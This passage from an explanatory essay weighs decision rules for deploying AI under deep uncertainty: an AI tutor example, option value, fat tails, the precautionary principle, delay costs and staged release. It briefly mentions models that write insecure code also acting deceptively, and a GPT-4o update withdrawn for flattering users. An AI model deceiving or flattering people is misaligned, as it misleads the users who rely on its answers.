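| Weighted worst case | 6 − 8*w* and 0, where *w* is the weight on the low end | Deploy it if *w* is below 0.75 |
| Permissive rule | Expected values at every *p* in the range | Either choice is allowed |

The third formula gives the low end a weight of *w* and the high end a weight of 1 − *w*, so the score is −2*w* + 6(1 − *w*). Four groups of officials could therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the tutor.

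### Objections to the cautious and middle rules

Critics usually complain that maximin is too pessimistic. For example, if the chance of harm were between 0 and 0.51, the expected value would be between +10 and −0.2, and someone following maximin would still reject the tutor. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He adds that maximin can even require people to pay to avoid free information.

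Maximin also depends heavily on what would happen without the tutor. If pupils will use unsupervised chatbots at home anyway, the expected value of not deploying might be anywhere between −4 and +1. Maximin then favours the tutor, because −2 is better than −4. This somewhat supports another of Cowen's arguments, that nobody can keep things as they are. But he is writing about AI as a whole, whereas a school system can turn down one product this year and still buy it, or a better one, next year.

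The midpoint rule is less pessimistic, but it depends heavily on the ends of the range, which are often the hardest to defend. If a critic persuades officials to raise the upper limit from 0.6 to 0.85, the midpoint falls from +2 to −0.5 and they reject the tutor, even if none of them thinks 0.85 is likely.

The weighted rule, a type the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, lets officials choose how cautious to be. But no evidence about the tutor can show which weight is right. Raising the weight from 0.7 to 0.8 changes the score from +0.4 to −0.4, so an official who picks the weight after seeing the range can justify whichever decision she already wanted.

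These three rules also share a stranger problem. Magnus Vinding, who defends rules that allow degrees of preference in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, gave an example of the problem when a critic raised it. Suppose officials are choosing between two tutors, A and B, and have four forecasts they can't rule out. The local economy will do well or badly whichever tutor they choose.

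| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 | Forecast 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| Tutor B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Local economy | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| A plus economy | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B plus economy | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

Considered alone, tutor A has the better low end and the better high end, so it wins under maximin, the midpoint rule and any choice of weight. Once officials include the economy, B wins under all of them, although the choice of tutor has no effect on the economy. Vinding replies that this may be reasonable, because officials should care about the total outcome and the economy affects the two ranges differently. That position is consistent, but it requires officials to decide how much of the world to include before they can compare the tutors.

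### Objections to the permissive rule

Under the permissive rule, which philosophers call *maximality*, an option is acceptable unless some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Mogensen finds this rule at least as plausible as its rivals, because it doesn't produce a preference that the evidence doesn't support. He uses it to argue that someone who wants to do the most good need not prefer funding bed nets over funding wishes for sick children, since the long-run effects of both are so unclear.

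The drawback is that officials who wanted advice get none. A stricter rule that Greaves considers would be worse. It allows an option only if no other option does better at *any* probability in the range, so it forbids both deploying the tutor and not deploying it.

The permissive rule can also let people pass up a guaranteed gain, as Mogensen explains with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose someone offers the officials two bets on whether exam results will rise. The first pays $15 if they don't rise and loses $10 if they do. The second pays $15 if they do rise and loses $10 if they don't. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But if the officials put the chance of a rise anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8, each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in that range, so the rule lets them decline both. For the same reason, they could adopt the tutor one year, scrap it the next and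 then adopt it again, paying for each change, without breaking the rule in any single decision. They can avoid this by judging a series of decisions as a whole.

Vinding mainly objects that the permissive rule's verdict changes too abruptly. The rule requires officials to deploy the tutor if the highest admissible chance of harm is 0.49, but lets them deploy it or not if that chance is 0.51. Under the midpoint rule, the same change only lowers the tutor's score from 3.1 to 2.9. DiGiovanni answers that the limits of the range may be so vague that officials can't tell whether the midpoint is above or below zero.

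In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Elliott Thornley tries to make the permissive rule more useful by excluding any option that isn't the best at any probability in the range. Suppose officials could give the tutor to half of the schools, with half the effect and an extra administrative cost of 0.5. The expected value would be 4.5 − 10*p*. The permissive rule allows this option because it beats full deployment when *p* is above 0.55 and beats doing nothing when *p* is below 0.45. But it is never the best of the three options. Tossing a coin between full deployment and none has an expected value of 5 − 10*p*, which is 0.5 higher whatever *p* is. Thornley would therefore reject the half-measure, at least if officials would learn nothing from it.

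That still leaves full deployment and no deployment. Thornley says he would normally choose between them by asking which is better at the single probability he would give if forced to name one. He therefore relies partly on the kind of number that imprecise probabilities were supposed to replace. He also accepted a commenter's objection that his practical test for excluding options, which compares each option with slight variations of it, doesn't work as he described it.

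Thornley's essay won a competition on these questions, and Vinding's came joint second. The competition was held on the EA Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. The organisers received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*), but the judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive answer. One judge objects in *Results* that an option gets very little support from being best at one admissible probability, because it may be terrible at another.

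### When officials may set unknown effects aside

*Bracketing* is the most careful version of the idea that people can ignore what they can't assess. Clifton (2025), in *Bracketing cluelessness*, proposes that people base decisions on the consequences they are not clueless about. In one version, officials consider whether the tutor makes each affected person better or worse off, leave out everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and add up the effects on the rest. They would count today's pupils, who learn more maths, and any teaching assistants who lose their jobs, but they might leave out most people who will be alive in 2080.

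Bracketing gives officials a principled reason to ignore some possible harms, but the same reasoning requires them to ignore unclear benefits. Officials may also get different answers depending on whether they consider people, places or moments in people's lives, and the method can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. One of the competition's judges doubts that it gives much guidance in practice, because an action may be clearly good for some people in the distant future and clearly bad for others.

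Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) argue in *Heuristics for clueless agents* that simpler rules of thumb are often a rational response to cluelessness. A school system might, for instance, judge every new teaching tool by what pupils learn in a trial and what teachers report after a term. Such a rule lets officials buy software without settling each time whether its long-run effects balance out, though it doesn't show that they do.

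Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't justify either deploying the AI tutor or rejecting it. Officials can leave out effects for which they have no reason to expect good rather than harm, and they have to leave out the benefits the vendor hopes for in 2080 too. They still have to count the known harms. Where they have specific reasons to expect both good and harm, someone who wants to deploy the tutor has to argue that the chance of harm is below the break-even point, or defend a rule that accepts the risk. Someone who wants to reject it has to argue that the chance is above that point, or defend a rule that doesn't accept the risk.

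The choice of rule matters less when the evidence is better or the stakes are less even. If research narrowed the chance of a bad outcome to between 0.2 and 0.45, the expected value of the tutor would be between +6 and +1, and all four rules would favour deploying it. If the chance stayed between 0.2 and 0.6 but the bad outcome were −100 instead of −10, perhaps because nobody could undo it, the expected value would be between −12 and −56, and all four would reject it.

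## When uncertain harms deserve extra weight

Suppose the school officials decide that the AI tutor's unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, and so average out to zero. Ignoring those effects and going by the trial results alone can still be a mistake, even if the officials aren't especially cautious and only want the highest expected value. It depends on whether anyone could undo the harm, how steeply the loss rises, how bad the worst outcomes are, and how fast the harm would spread.

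### Harms that nobody can undo

*Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to wild land that nobody could restore once it was developed. People may later learn that the land is worth more as wilderness, but they can use that knowledge only if they have left the land alone. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible commitment.

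Suppose the tutor brings a benefit of 4 in its first year. Its later effects will be worth either +20 or −20, with equal probability, and the officials will know which by the end of that year.

| Choice | First year | Later years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy for good | 4 | ½ × 20 − ½ × 20 = 0 | 4 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 | 10 |
| Deploy, and withdraw if it goes badly | 4 | ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 | 14 |

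If the officials can never withdraw the tutor, waiting is better by 6, even though the tutor's later effects average zero. Permanent deployment would be better than waiting only if the first-year benefit exceeded 10. If they can withdraw the tutor completely, they should deploy it at once.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that withdrawing the tutor still leaves some harm, *r*, because a few teachers have already left the profession. Deployment is then worth 14 − *r*/2, so waiting is better once *r* is above 8. The officials therefore need only show that they could undo at least 60 per cent of the damage.

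The calculation also assumes that the officials will learn the answer while they wait. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If the officials can learn only by deploying the system, they will face the same gamble a year later, and waiting is worth nothing. Even permanent deployment, valued at 4, is then better than waiting. A school system can often learn from others that have gone first, but not if they all wait for one another. A small trial can also produce information, which is one reason to release a system in stages.

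The effects of delay can be irreversible too. A pupil who spends her last year at school without a useful tutor won't get that year back. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, noted a similar problem in climate policy, where both emitting greenhouse gases and investing heavily in partly unnecessary clean technology may turn out to be hugely expensive mistakes that nobody can reverse.

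Companies can usually withdraw AI systems that run on their own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them. Changing users' habits is harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people objected that it soon restored the older model for paying subscribers.

Publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is the clearest case of irreversible deployment. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, nobody could withdraw the model, because anyone who had downloaded a copy could keep it and change it. However, publishing weights also produces information, because outside researchers can study the model more closely. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that the relevant risk is only what an open model adds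 to what people could already do with closed models and search engines. If that added risk is small, it matters less that nobody can withdraw the model.

### Losses that grow faster than their cause

When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can take patients to nearby hospitals, but if twenty hospitals' computers fail on the same day, there may be nowhere to take them. The loss from twenty failures is then more than twenty times the loss from one. Mathematicians call a loss that rises ever more steeply *convex*.

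Suppose the loss equals the square of the number of hospitals that fail. If ten are certain to fail, the loss is 100. If either none or twenty will fail, with equal chances, the average number is still ten, but the average loss is (0 + 400) ÷ 2 = 200. For a loss of this shape,

average loss = (average disturbance)² + variance

so uncertainty about the disturbance adds to the expected loss even when the average stays the same. Someone who plans for the average case will underestimate the harm by exactly the variance, which is 100 in this example.

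This is a reason to worry about many organisations using the same model. Suppose each of the twenty hospitals has a 50 per cent chance of a failure, an unrealistically high figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the average loss is 200. If they use twenty separately built systems that fail independently, about ten will usually fail, and the average loss is 105. Each hospital's own risk is the same in both cases, so a manager who looked only at her own hospital would see no difference.

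Kolt and colleagues warn that failures may be linked in this way when many products depend on the same *foundation model*, a large model that developers adapt to different uses. They cite evidence that models that write insecure code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively, so a fault in one use may signal faults in apparently unrelated ones. But sharing a model is cheaper, and its developer can repair a fault for everyone at once.

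People often can't tell how steeply losses will rise as disturbances grow, because they have mostly seen small ones. Weitzman criticised how economists dealt with this problem in the case of climate change. They commonly assumed that *T* degrees of warming would multiply consumption by 1 ÷ (1 + *gT*²), and he thought they did so only because the formula was familiar. He preferred e^(−*gT*²), which can fit the same evidence. If *g* is 0.004, both formulas give a loss of about 2.5 per cent at 2.5 degrees. At 20 degrees, the first leaves 38 per cent of consumption and the second only 20 per cent. Weitzman admitted he could not prove his formula right, though nobody could prove it wrong either. For the same reason, a trial of an AI system in three hospitals is weak evidence of what would happen if the system failed in every hospital.

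Gains can also be convex, and then uncertainty raises their average value. Suppose an AI system proposes two drugs, each with an independent, equal chance of being worth 0 or 20, and a laboratory can test both and keep the better one. The laboratory gets 20 three times out of four, or 15 on average. If each drug were certain to be worth 10, it would get only 10. An uncertain technology is therefore more attractive when people can easily discard the failures than when the failures arrive all at once.

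### Very unlikely, very bad outcomes

The average harm may depend almost entirely on a few extreme outcomes. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) compare body weight with wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people together. Statisticians say weight has *thin tails* and wealth has *fat tails*. Retweet counts also have fat tails, and harms may too.

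Weitzman's *dismal theorem* is an extreme version of this argument. People have to estimate how variable the world is from limited past data, so even if outcomes follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, nobody knows exactly how wide the curve is. Allowing for that doubt gives the forecast fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than the bell curve suggests. The theorem also assumes that losing a given amount hurts more the poorer people already are. As disasters get worse, the harm they do then grows faster than their probability shrinks. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption therefore has no upper limit, and society should apparently give up almost everything it has today to protect against disaster.

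Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed with a simpler model that fat tails alone don't lead to this result. In his model, α measures how sharply hardship rises as people get poorer, and *k* measures how quickly the probability of extreme poverty falls away. The expected loss is finite only if

*k* + 2 − α > 0

If α is 2.5 and *k* is 1.5, a level of consumption ten times lower is about 32 times as bad but 316 times less likely. Each tenfold step into the tail therefore adds a tenth as much as the one before, and the total is finite. If α is 3.5 and *k* is 1, the same step is 316 times as bad but 100 times less likely, so each step adds about three times as much as the last and the total is infinite.

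Nordhaus also thought it unrealistic to treat the worst case as infinitely bad. If it were, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a number with a million zeros. But societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

Weitzman expected this objection and put a limit on the harm himself, but he replied that the answer then depends on the limit, which nobody knows. In one of his examples, a catastrophe that ends all life has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening, and avoiding it is worth 1,000 times a person's yearly consumption. People should then give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to prevent it. If avoiding it is worth 100 times yearly consumption, roughly the value economists use for a single human life, the same formula gives 33 per cent. This sensitivity makes it hard to get a precise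 answer from cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't show that the higher figure is right.

Nordhaus's most useful objection for AI is that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing can stop an asteroid, its size makes no difference to what people should do. Similarly, a school system that turns down an AI tutor probably does nothing to prevent another company from building a dangerous model. The worst harms AI could cause are a reason against a particular deployment only if stopping that deployment would make them less likely.

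Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed less than their theorems suggest. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. Nordhaus found no case in which the tail leaves people without a best policy, but agreed that extreme events are sometimes extremely important. He suggested repeating an analysis with rarer and rarer events. For example, an engineer who keeps new buildings 100 metres from a fault line because of once-a-century earthquakes should check whether once-in-a-thousand-years earthquakes would change that distance. If the distance hardly changes, she can stop adding rarer earthquakes to the analysis.

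In 2009 Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes comparable to climate change in their worst case, though he felt none was as pressing. People now disagree widely about AI. Forecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave very different estimates of the risk of extinction, and none could point to past cases.

There is more evidence about whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against such uses because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July. The research group Active Site tested the danger in a randomised trial that summer, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks like those needed to build a virus. About 5 per cent of those who had language models completed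 the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had only the internet. This suggests that practical skill was still a barrier in mid-2025. The result is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable, and a trial of novices can't measure the risk from an expert.

### Harms that spread

Kolt and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis itself can support early action in complex systems. When a harm spreads from one system to another, delay multiplies the damage, whereas early safeguards, such as extra restrictions on a model after worrying test results, usually only add to the burden. On this view, the case for strong measures can weaken as evidence improves. Kolt and colleagues compare the situation to a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before anyone has complete information and may be useless afterwards.

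Suppose several power companies use an AI system that may have a fault. If the fault exists, the total harm is 1 now and doubles every month until it reaches 64 after six months. Safeguards would hold the harm at 1 and cost 3 a month, or 18 over the six months. If *p* is the chance that the fault exists, acting now prevents an expected harm of 63*p*, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 18 ÷ 63, or about 0.29. The doubling strengthens the case for acting early, but a regulator who thinks there is a one in ten chance of a fault should still hold off.

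The result depends heavily on the time period. Over three months, safeguards cost 9 and prevent a harm of only 7, so they aren't worth it even if the fault certainly exists. Over twelve months, they cost 36 and prevent a harm of 4,095, so a 1 per cent chance of the fault is enough to justify them. But few harms keep doubling for a year. In the pandemic, people became more careful as cases rose, and a harm can also stop growing because there are no more people or machines for it to affect. If the total harm in this example stopped growing at 16, six months of safeguards would cost more than they could save.

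The better choice also depends on whether the regulator can detect the harm before it grows large. Suppose she can detect the fault after two months, when the harm has reached 4, and can stop it there by spending the full 18. Waiting then leads to a total loss of 22 if the fault exists and none if it doesn't. Acting now leads to a loss of 18, plus the initial harm of 1 if the fault exists. Acting now is therefore better only if *p* is above 18 ÷ 21, or about 0.86. This means Kolt and colleagues' argument is strongest for harms that stay hidden while they grow. They believe AI often causes such harms, because by the time people understand a system's effects, it may be too late to do much about them.

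Their main test for giving uncertain harms extra weight is how closely an AI system is connected to other systems. For example, a faulty model that controls water treatment could harm public health and wildlife far beyond the plant. They criticise the European Union's AI Act because it defines systemic risk through effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", which leaves out many of the chains of failure that worry them.

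On 18 November 2025, a faulty file disrupted the network of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. The file supplied data to a machine-learning model that distinguishes people from bots. It had grown to twice its expected size, and the software that read it crashed around the world. The outage affected services including ChatGPT and the social network X. Because so many systems were closely connected to Cloudflare, the harm spread widely within minutes, too fast for any regulator to act. But everyone could see it, and engineers restored most traffic in about three hours.

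Slower effects are harder to detect. If people gradually get worse at checking AI-written work, each organisation may notice only a few more mistakes than usual, and the cause may take years to become clear. But such a change probably doesn't double every month. Nobody has yet shown that a deployed AI system is causing a social harm that is at once hidden, fast-growing and hard to reverse, though if a harm were hidden, it would be difficult to show that it had the other two properties.

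### Versions of the precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Versions differ greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. The Wingspread statement of 1998, by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, says precautionary measures *should* be taken against threats of harm, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

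Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 was close to the Rio version of the precautionary principle. Because of its doubts, the company released the model with added protections rather than withholding it until it had proved the model safe.

Taleb and colleagues argue that if an action's harm could spread through a whole system and cause *ruin*, nobody should take that action without near-certainty that it is safe, whatever its benefits. Ruin means a loss from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction. They limit this rule to those few cases and accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for other harms. They would therefore severely restrict genetically modified crops but not nuclear power, because they think a nuclear accident does limited and better understood damage.

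One argument for giving uncertain harms extra weight is that small risks of ruin add up. Taking an action once may look reasonable if it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending everything, but the same reasoning will justify taking it again. After 10,000 such actions the chance of ruin is 63 per cent, and after 30,000 it is 95 per cent. Past survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe the ruinous outcome.

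This is a good argument against judging every release of a powerful model separately. It doesn't show that ruin is inevitable, because that conclusion requires the risk to stay about the same each time. If people learn enough to halve the risk with every attempt, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000.

They also argue that ruin is an infinite harm, because it destroys the whole future, so no finite benefit can make up for any chance of it. But refusing a technology may also carry some chance of ruin, since an AI system, for example, might help stop a deadly pandemic. If both choices have infinite expected harm, the rule gives no way to choose between them. Taleb and colleagues reply that natural risks of ruin are practically zero, since life has survived for about three billion years. That record can't show that the risks from engineered diseases or nuclear war are low, because both are recent.

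This is close to the objection that Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes to all strong versions of the principle. He says such a principle "leads in no direction at all" because both regulating and not regulating create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option, including inaction. People think it gives guidance because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value gains of the same size, and they tend to believe that nature is benign and new technology dangerous. Sunstein doesn't oppose spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster, which he compares to buying insurance, but he wants regulators to consider all the risks, including those that regulation creates.

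Sunstein's objection is decisive against a rule that applies to any harm. It is weaker against a rule that applies only to ruin, because in many decisions only one option carries a realistic chance of ruin. But it is hard to judge which chances are realistic. Taleb and colleagues and Weitzman both worry about fat tails, yet they disagree about genetically modified crops. Weitzman considered a disaster extremely unlikely because nature has already tried countless mutations, few of which survived. The Parrott Lab, a plant-science group, similarly objects that Taleb and colleagues ignore biological constraints. Judging the risk from these crops took knowledge of plants as well as of the risk's structure, and judging the risk from AI will likewise take knowledge of what models can do.

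The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in 2006. He would choose the option with the best worst case, but only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
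3. The other options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

The AI tutor fails the second condition, because the officials care a lot about how much pupils learn, and it probably fails the third too. Several companies say they want to build systems far more capable than people in every field. Such systems meet the third condition, because they might cause human extinction. People who favour building them usually dispute that they meet the fourth. Many also dispute that they meet the second, because they hope the systems would cure diseases and end poverty, which they don't regard as minor gains.

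The 2009 reply *There is no core to precaution* argues for describing precaution as a handful of separate cautious practices, like those navigators use, instead of one central rule. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) questions the first condition in particular, arguing that the best reason for precaution is that worse outcomes deserve more attention, even when people know the exact probabilities. If that is right, a serious harm deserves extra weight because of its severity rather than its uncertainty, and better forecasts would not remove the case for caution.

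The same disagreement continues over AI. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that justifies choosing the policy with the best worst case. Sunstein, in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, also names AI as a possible example of a risk whose probabilities are unknown, but warns that removing the worst case may cost too much, create new risks or rule out "miracles". AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommends separate rules for particular uses of language models instead of one general rule. Separate rules work better for harms confined to one use, such as a mistake in a medical summary, than for dangerous knowledge, which the same chatbot might also provide.

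### What delay costs

A strict drug regulator protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps useful ones from them while it waits for evidence. Deaths caused by the delay are as serious as deaths caused by a dangerous drug, but the victims are much harder to identify, which is why Sunstein uses drug regulation as one of his examples.

The Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening gives a rough estimate of the harm delay can do. Radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. In a programme that screens a million women a year, a one-year delay would leave about 1,400 more cancers undetected at that screening. Some of these cancers would never have caused any harm, so this figure overstates the loss. The risk of using the software is limited because a hospital can switch it off, radiologists still make the decisions, and a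 mistake affects one patient at a time. Delay would therefore do substantial harm and add very little safety beyond what the trial has already provided.

Delay can also leave people open to attack. If the researchers who used AI to find the PHP flaws had waited until they understood all the effects of using it this way, attackers might have found the flaws first.

Forgone growth is harder to estimate but could be much larger. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year. A one-year delay would leave income about 1 per cent lower in every later year than it would have been, because the economy never catches up. This loss multiplies with time, like the harms that worry Kolt and colleagues. Their claim that precaution has additive costs is reasonable for an extra round of testing, but not for a long ban on a technology that raises growth.

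*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a ban. The agreement would halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades, and set conservative limits because nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies. According to the paper, a five-year pause might not be long enough. It also argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade governments, but acknowledges that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree.

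The growth figures allow a simple test of this argument. If a year's delay costs 1 per cent of all future income, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it, the delay is worth it when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. If the total risk is 10 per cent, the delay would have to remove about a tenth of it, and if the risk is 3 per cent, the median AI expert's estimate in 2022, about a third. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, even eliminating the risk would not justify a year's delay under these assumptions.

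The test counts lives only through income, and it treats an extra 1 per cent of income as equally valuable to rich and poor generations. A smaller reduction in risk would justify waiting if people in a richer future care less about extra income than about surviving to enjoy it, but a larger one would be needed if AI would also save many lives. The growth figure is also a guess. Still, the calculation shows that people need to know both how large the risk is and how much a year of waiting would reduce it.

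People also disagree about whether slowing AI development would reduce the risk. Companies might use the extra time to find ways of controlling advanced systems, or less careful developers might catch up. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will spread through society slowly enough for people to adapt, and that restricting it to a few trusted developers could make society more fragile. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up is some evidence against relying on a slow pace, but it concerns how quickly companies can build models, not how quickly other people adopt them.

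Societies can also reduce risk by spending money instead of delaying a technology. The economist Charles Jones noted in 2025 that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output during the pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests that spending on a similar scale to reduce it could be worthwhile. That spending would not require anyone to give up the screening software, as a ban would.

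## How to deploy and regulate while effects are still being learned

A government that allows a technology but tries to limit its risks has to write rules while people are still learning what the technology does. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people could easily change a technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

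Collingridge used the car as an example. In the 1900s a British Royal Commission thought the worst effect of cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, which officials could do something about. By the time later generations understood what cars did to the air and to city centres, millions of people already lived in places they could reach only by car.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two responses to Collingridge's dilemma. Governments can keep their rules flexible, or researchers can try to work out early which futures a technology might lead to. Collingridge mostly recommended flexibility. Genus and Stirling report that he wanted people to keep several technologies available, choose ones that tolerate mistakes, and limit how entrenched any of them becomes. A school system could follow this advice by buying AI tutors from two suppliers on short contracts and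 storing pupils' records in a format that any supplier's product can read. This would probably cost more than a single ten-year contract.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for AI, which it calls the *evidence dilemma*. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees from over 30 countries. The best AI models improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks comes in slowly and major laws take years. Governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, but if they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work. This second risk adds to Collingridge's worry that technologies become hard to change.

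Some rules already fit the technology less well than when they were written. Several governments impose extra duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, and the thresholds don't count that computation.

The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentions two approaches that may ease the dilemma. In one, a release can go ahead while the evidence is unclear, but new evidence of a risk triggers a safeguard that the company or government chose beforehand. In the other, the developer can't release a model until it provides evidence of safety.

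### Choosing without a forecast

*Robust decision making* is a method for choosing a policy when nobody can agree on a forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it for planners who face deep uncertainty. They use a computer to test a few policies against many possible futures, look for the conditions under which each policy fails, change the policies to deal with those failures, and test them again. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) stresses that the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

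In the late 2000s, researchers at RAND, the American institute where Lempert works, tested a Californian water agency's long-term plan against about 200 futures. The plan did badly mainly when a drier climate combined with smaller water imports and less rain soaking into the ground. The agency could then prepare for that combination without first settling how likely it was.

The same steps can be applied to the AI tutor in a small example. Suppose officials consider three policies and three futures. A policy's *regret* in a given future is how far its value falls below that of the best available policy in that future. The table gives each policy's value, with its regret in brackets.

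| Policy | Tutor helps | Harm appears within a year | Harm appears after five years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every school now | 10 (0) | −10 (10) | −10 (10) | 10 |
| One-year pilot, then every school if all looks well | 8 (2) | −1 (1) | −8 (8) | 8 |
| No tutor | 0 (10) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 10 |

The pilot has the lowest maximum regret. Maximin, which compares only each option's worst result, would lead to having no tutor, because it doesn't count the benefit pupils would miss if the tutor works.

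The pilot can't detect harm that appears after it ends, so the officials revise it. After the first year, they extend the tutor to two thirds of the schools, leave the rest without it for five years, and keep enough teachers to manage if they have to withdraw it. Suppose this plan is worth 6, −1 and −3 in the three futures. Its regrets are then 4, 1 and 3, so its largest regret is half the pilot's largest regret.

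The revised plan's value is 2 lower than the pilot's if the tutor helps and 5 higher if the tutor does slow harm. Its expected value is therefore higher whenever slow harm is more than 0.4 times as likely as the tutor helping. Officials who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether the ratio is above 0.4.

However, when a decision is based on regret, a vendor could change it by adding an offer that it expects everyone to refuse. Suppose the vendor offers a more ambitious package, worth 15 if it helps and −20 in either of the other futures. Its largest regret is 20, so nobody using this rule would buy it. But it raises the best possible result in the first future from 10 to 15, which raises the revised plan's largest regret to 9. The simple pilot, still at 8, now wins.

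A more basic limit is that a computer can test a policy only against futures that someone has described. Water planners can list most of what can go wrong with a reservoir, but nobody can do the same for a language model.

### Release as an experiment

Releasing a system in stages can reveal effects that nobody modelled, but only if someone measures them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand pupils in a Turkish secondary school. During practice sessions, pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems correctly than those without one. In a later exam without the chatbot, those pupils scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it, a harm that practice scores alone would not have revealed. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did no significant harm in the exam.

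Laboratory tests before release are no substitute for observing a model's effects in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to sound warm made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than other models, yet scored similarly on standard tests.

Detecting rare harms requires large trials. If a pilot with 3,000 pupils produces no serious incidents, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. (Dividing three by the number of pupils gives the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence.) Among five million pupils, that rate would mean about 5,000 incidents.

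Harms that develop slowly take long periods of observation to detect. If an AI tutor puts people off teaching, applications to training courses might fall within a year or two, but a shortage of experienced teachers could take a decade to develop. A child who starts using the tutor at six will leave school at eighteen, and by then the vendor will have replaced the model many times. Bengio and colleagues found little long-term research on how AI affects people's ability to think and decide for themselves, and no established way to measure how such effects add up across a society. Officials can watch early signs such as course applications, but these are useful only if they predict the later harm.

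A small trial can also miss effects that depend on how many people use a system. Suppose a housing office gets 1,000 complaints a month and can handle 1,200. A company gives a complaint-writing chatbot to 2 per cent of the tenants who complain, and they each send three times as many complaints as before. The total rises to 1,040, so the trial shows no delays. If every complaining tenant had the chatbot, the office would get 3,000.

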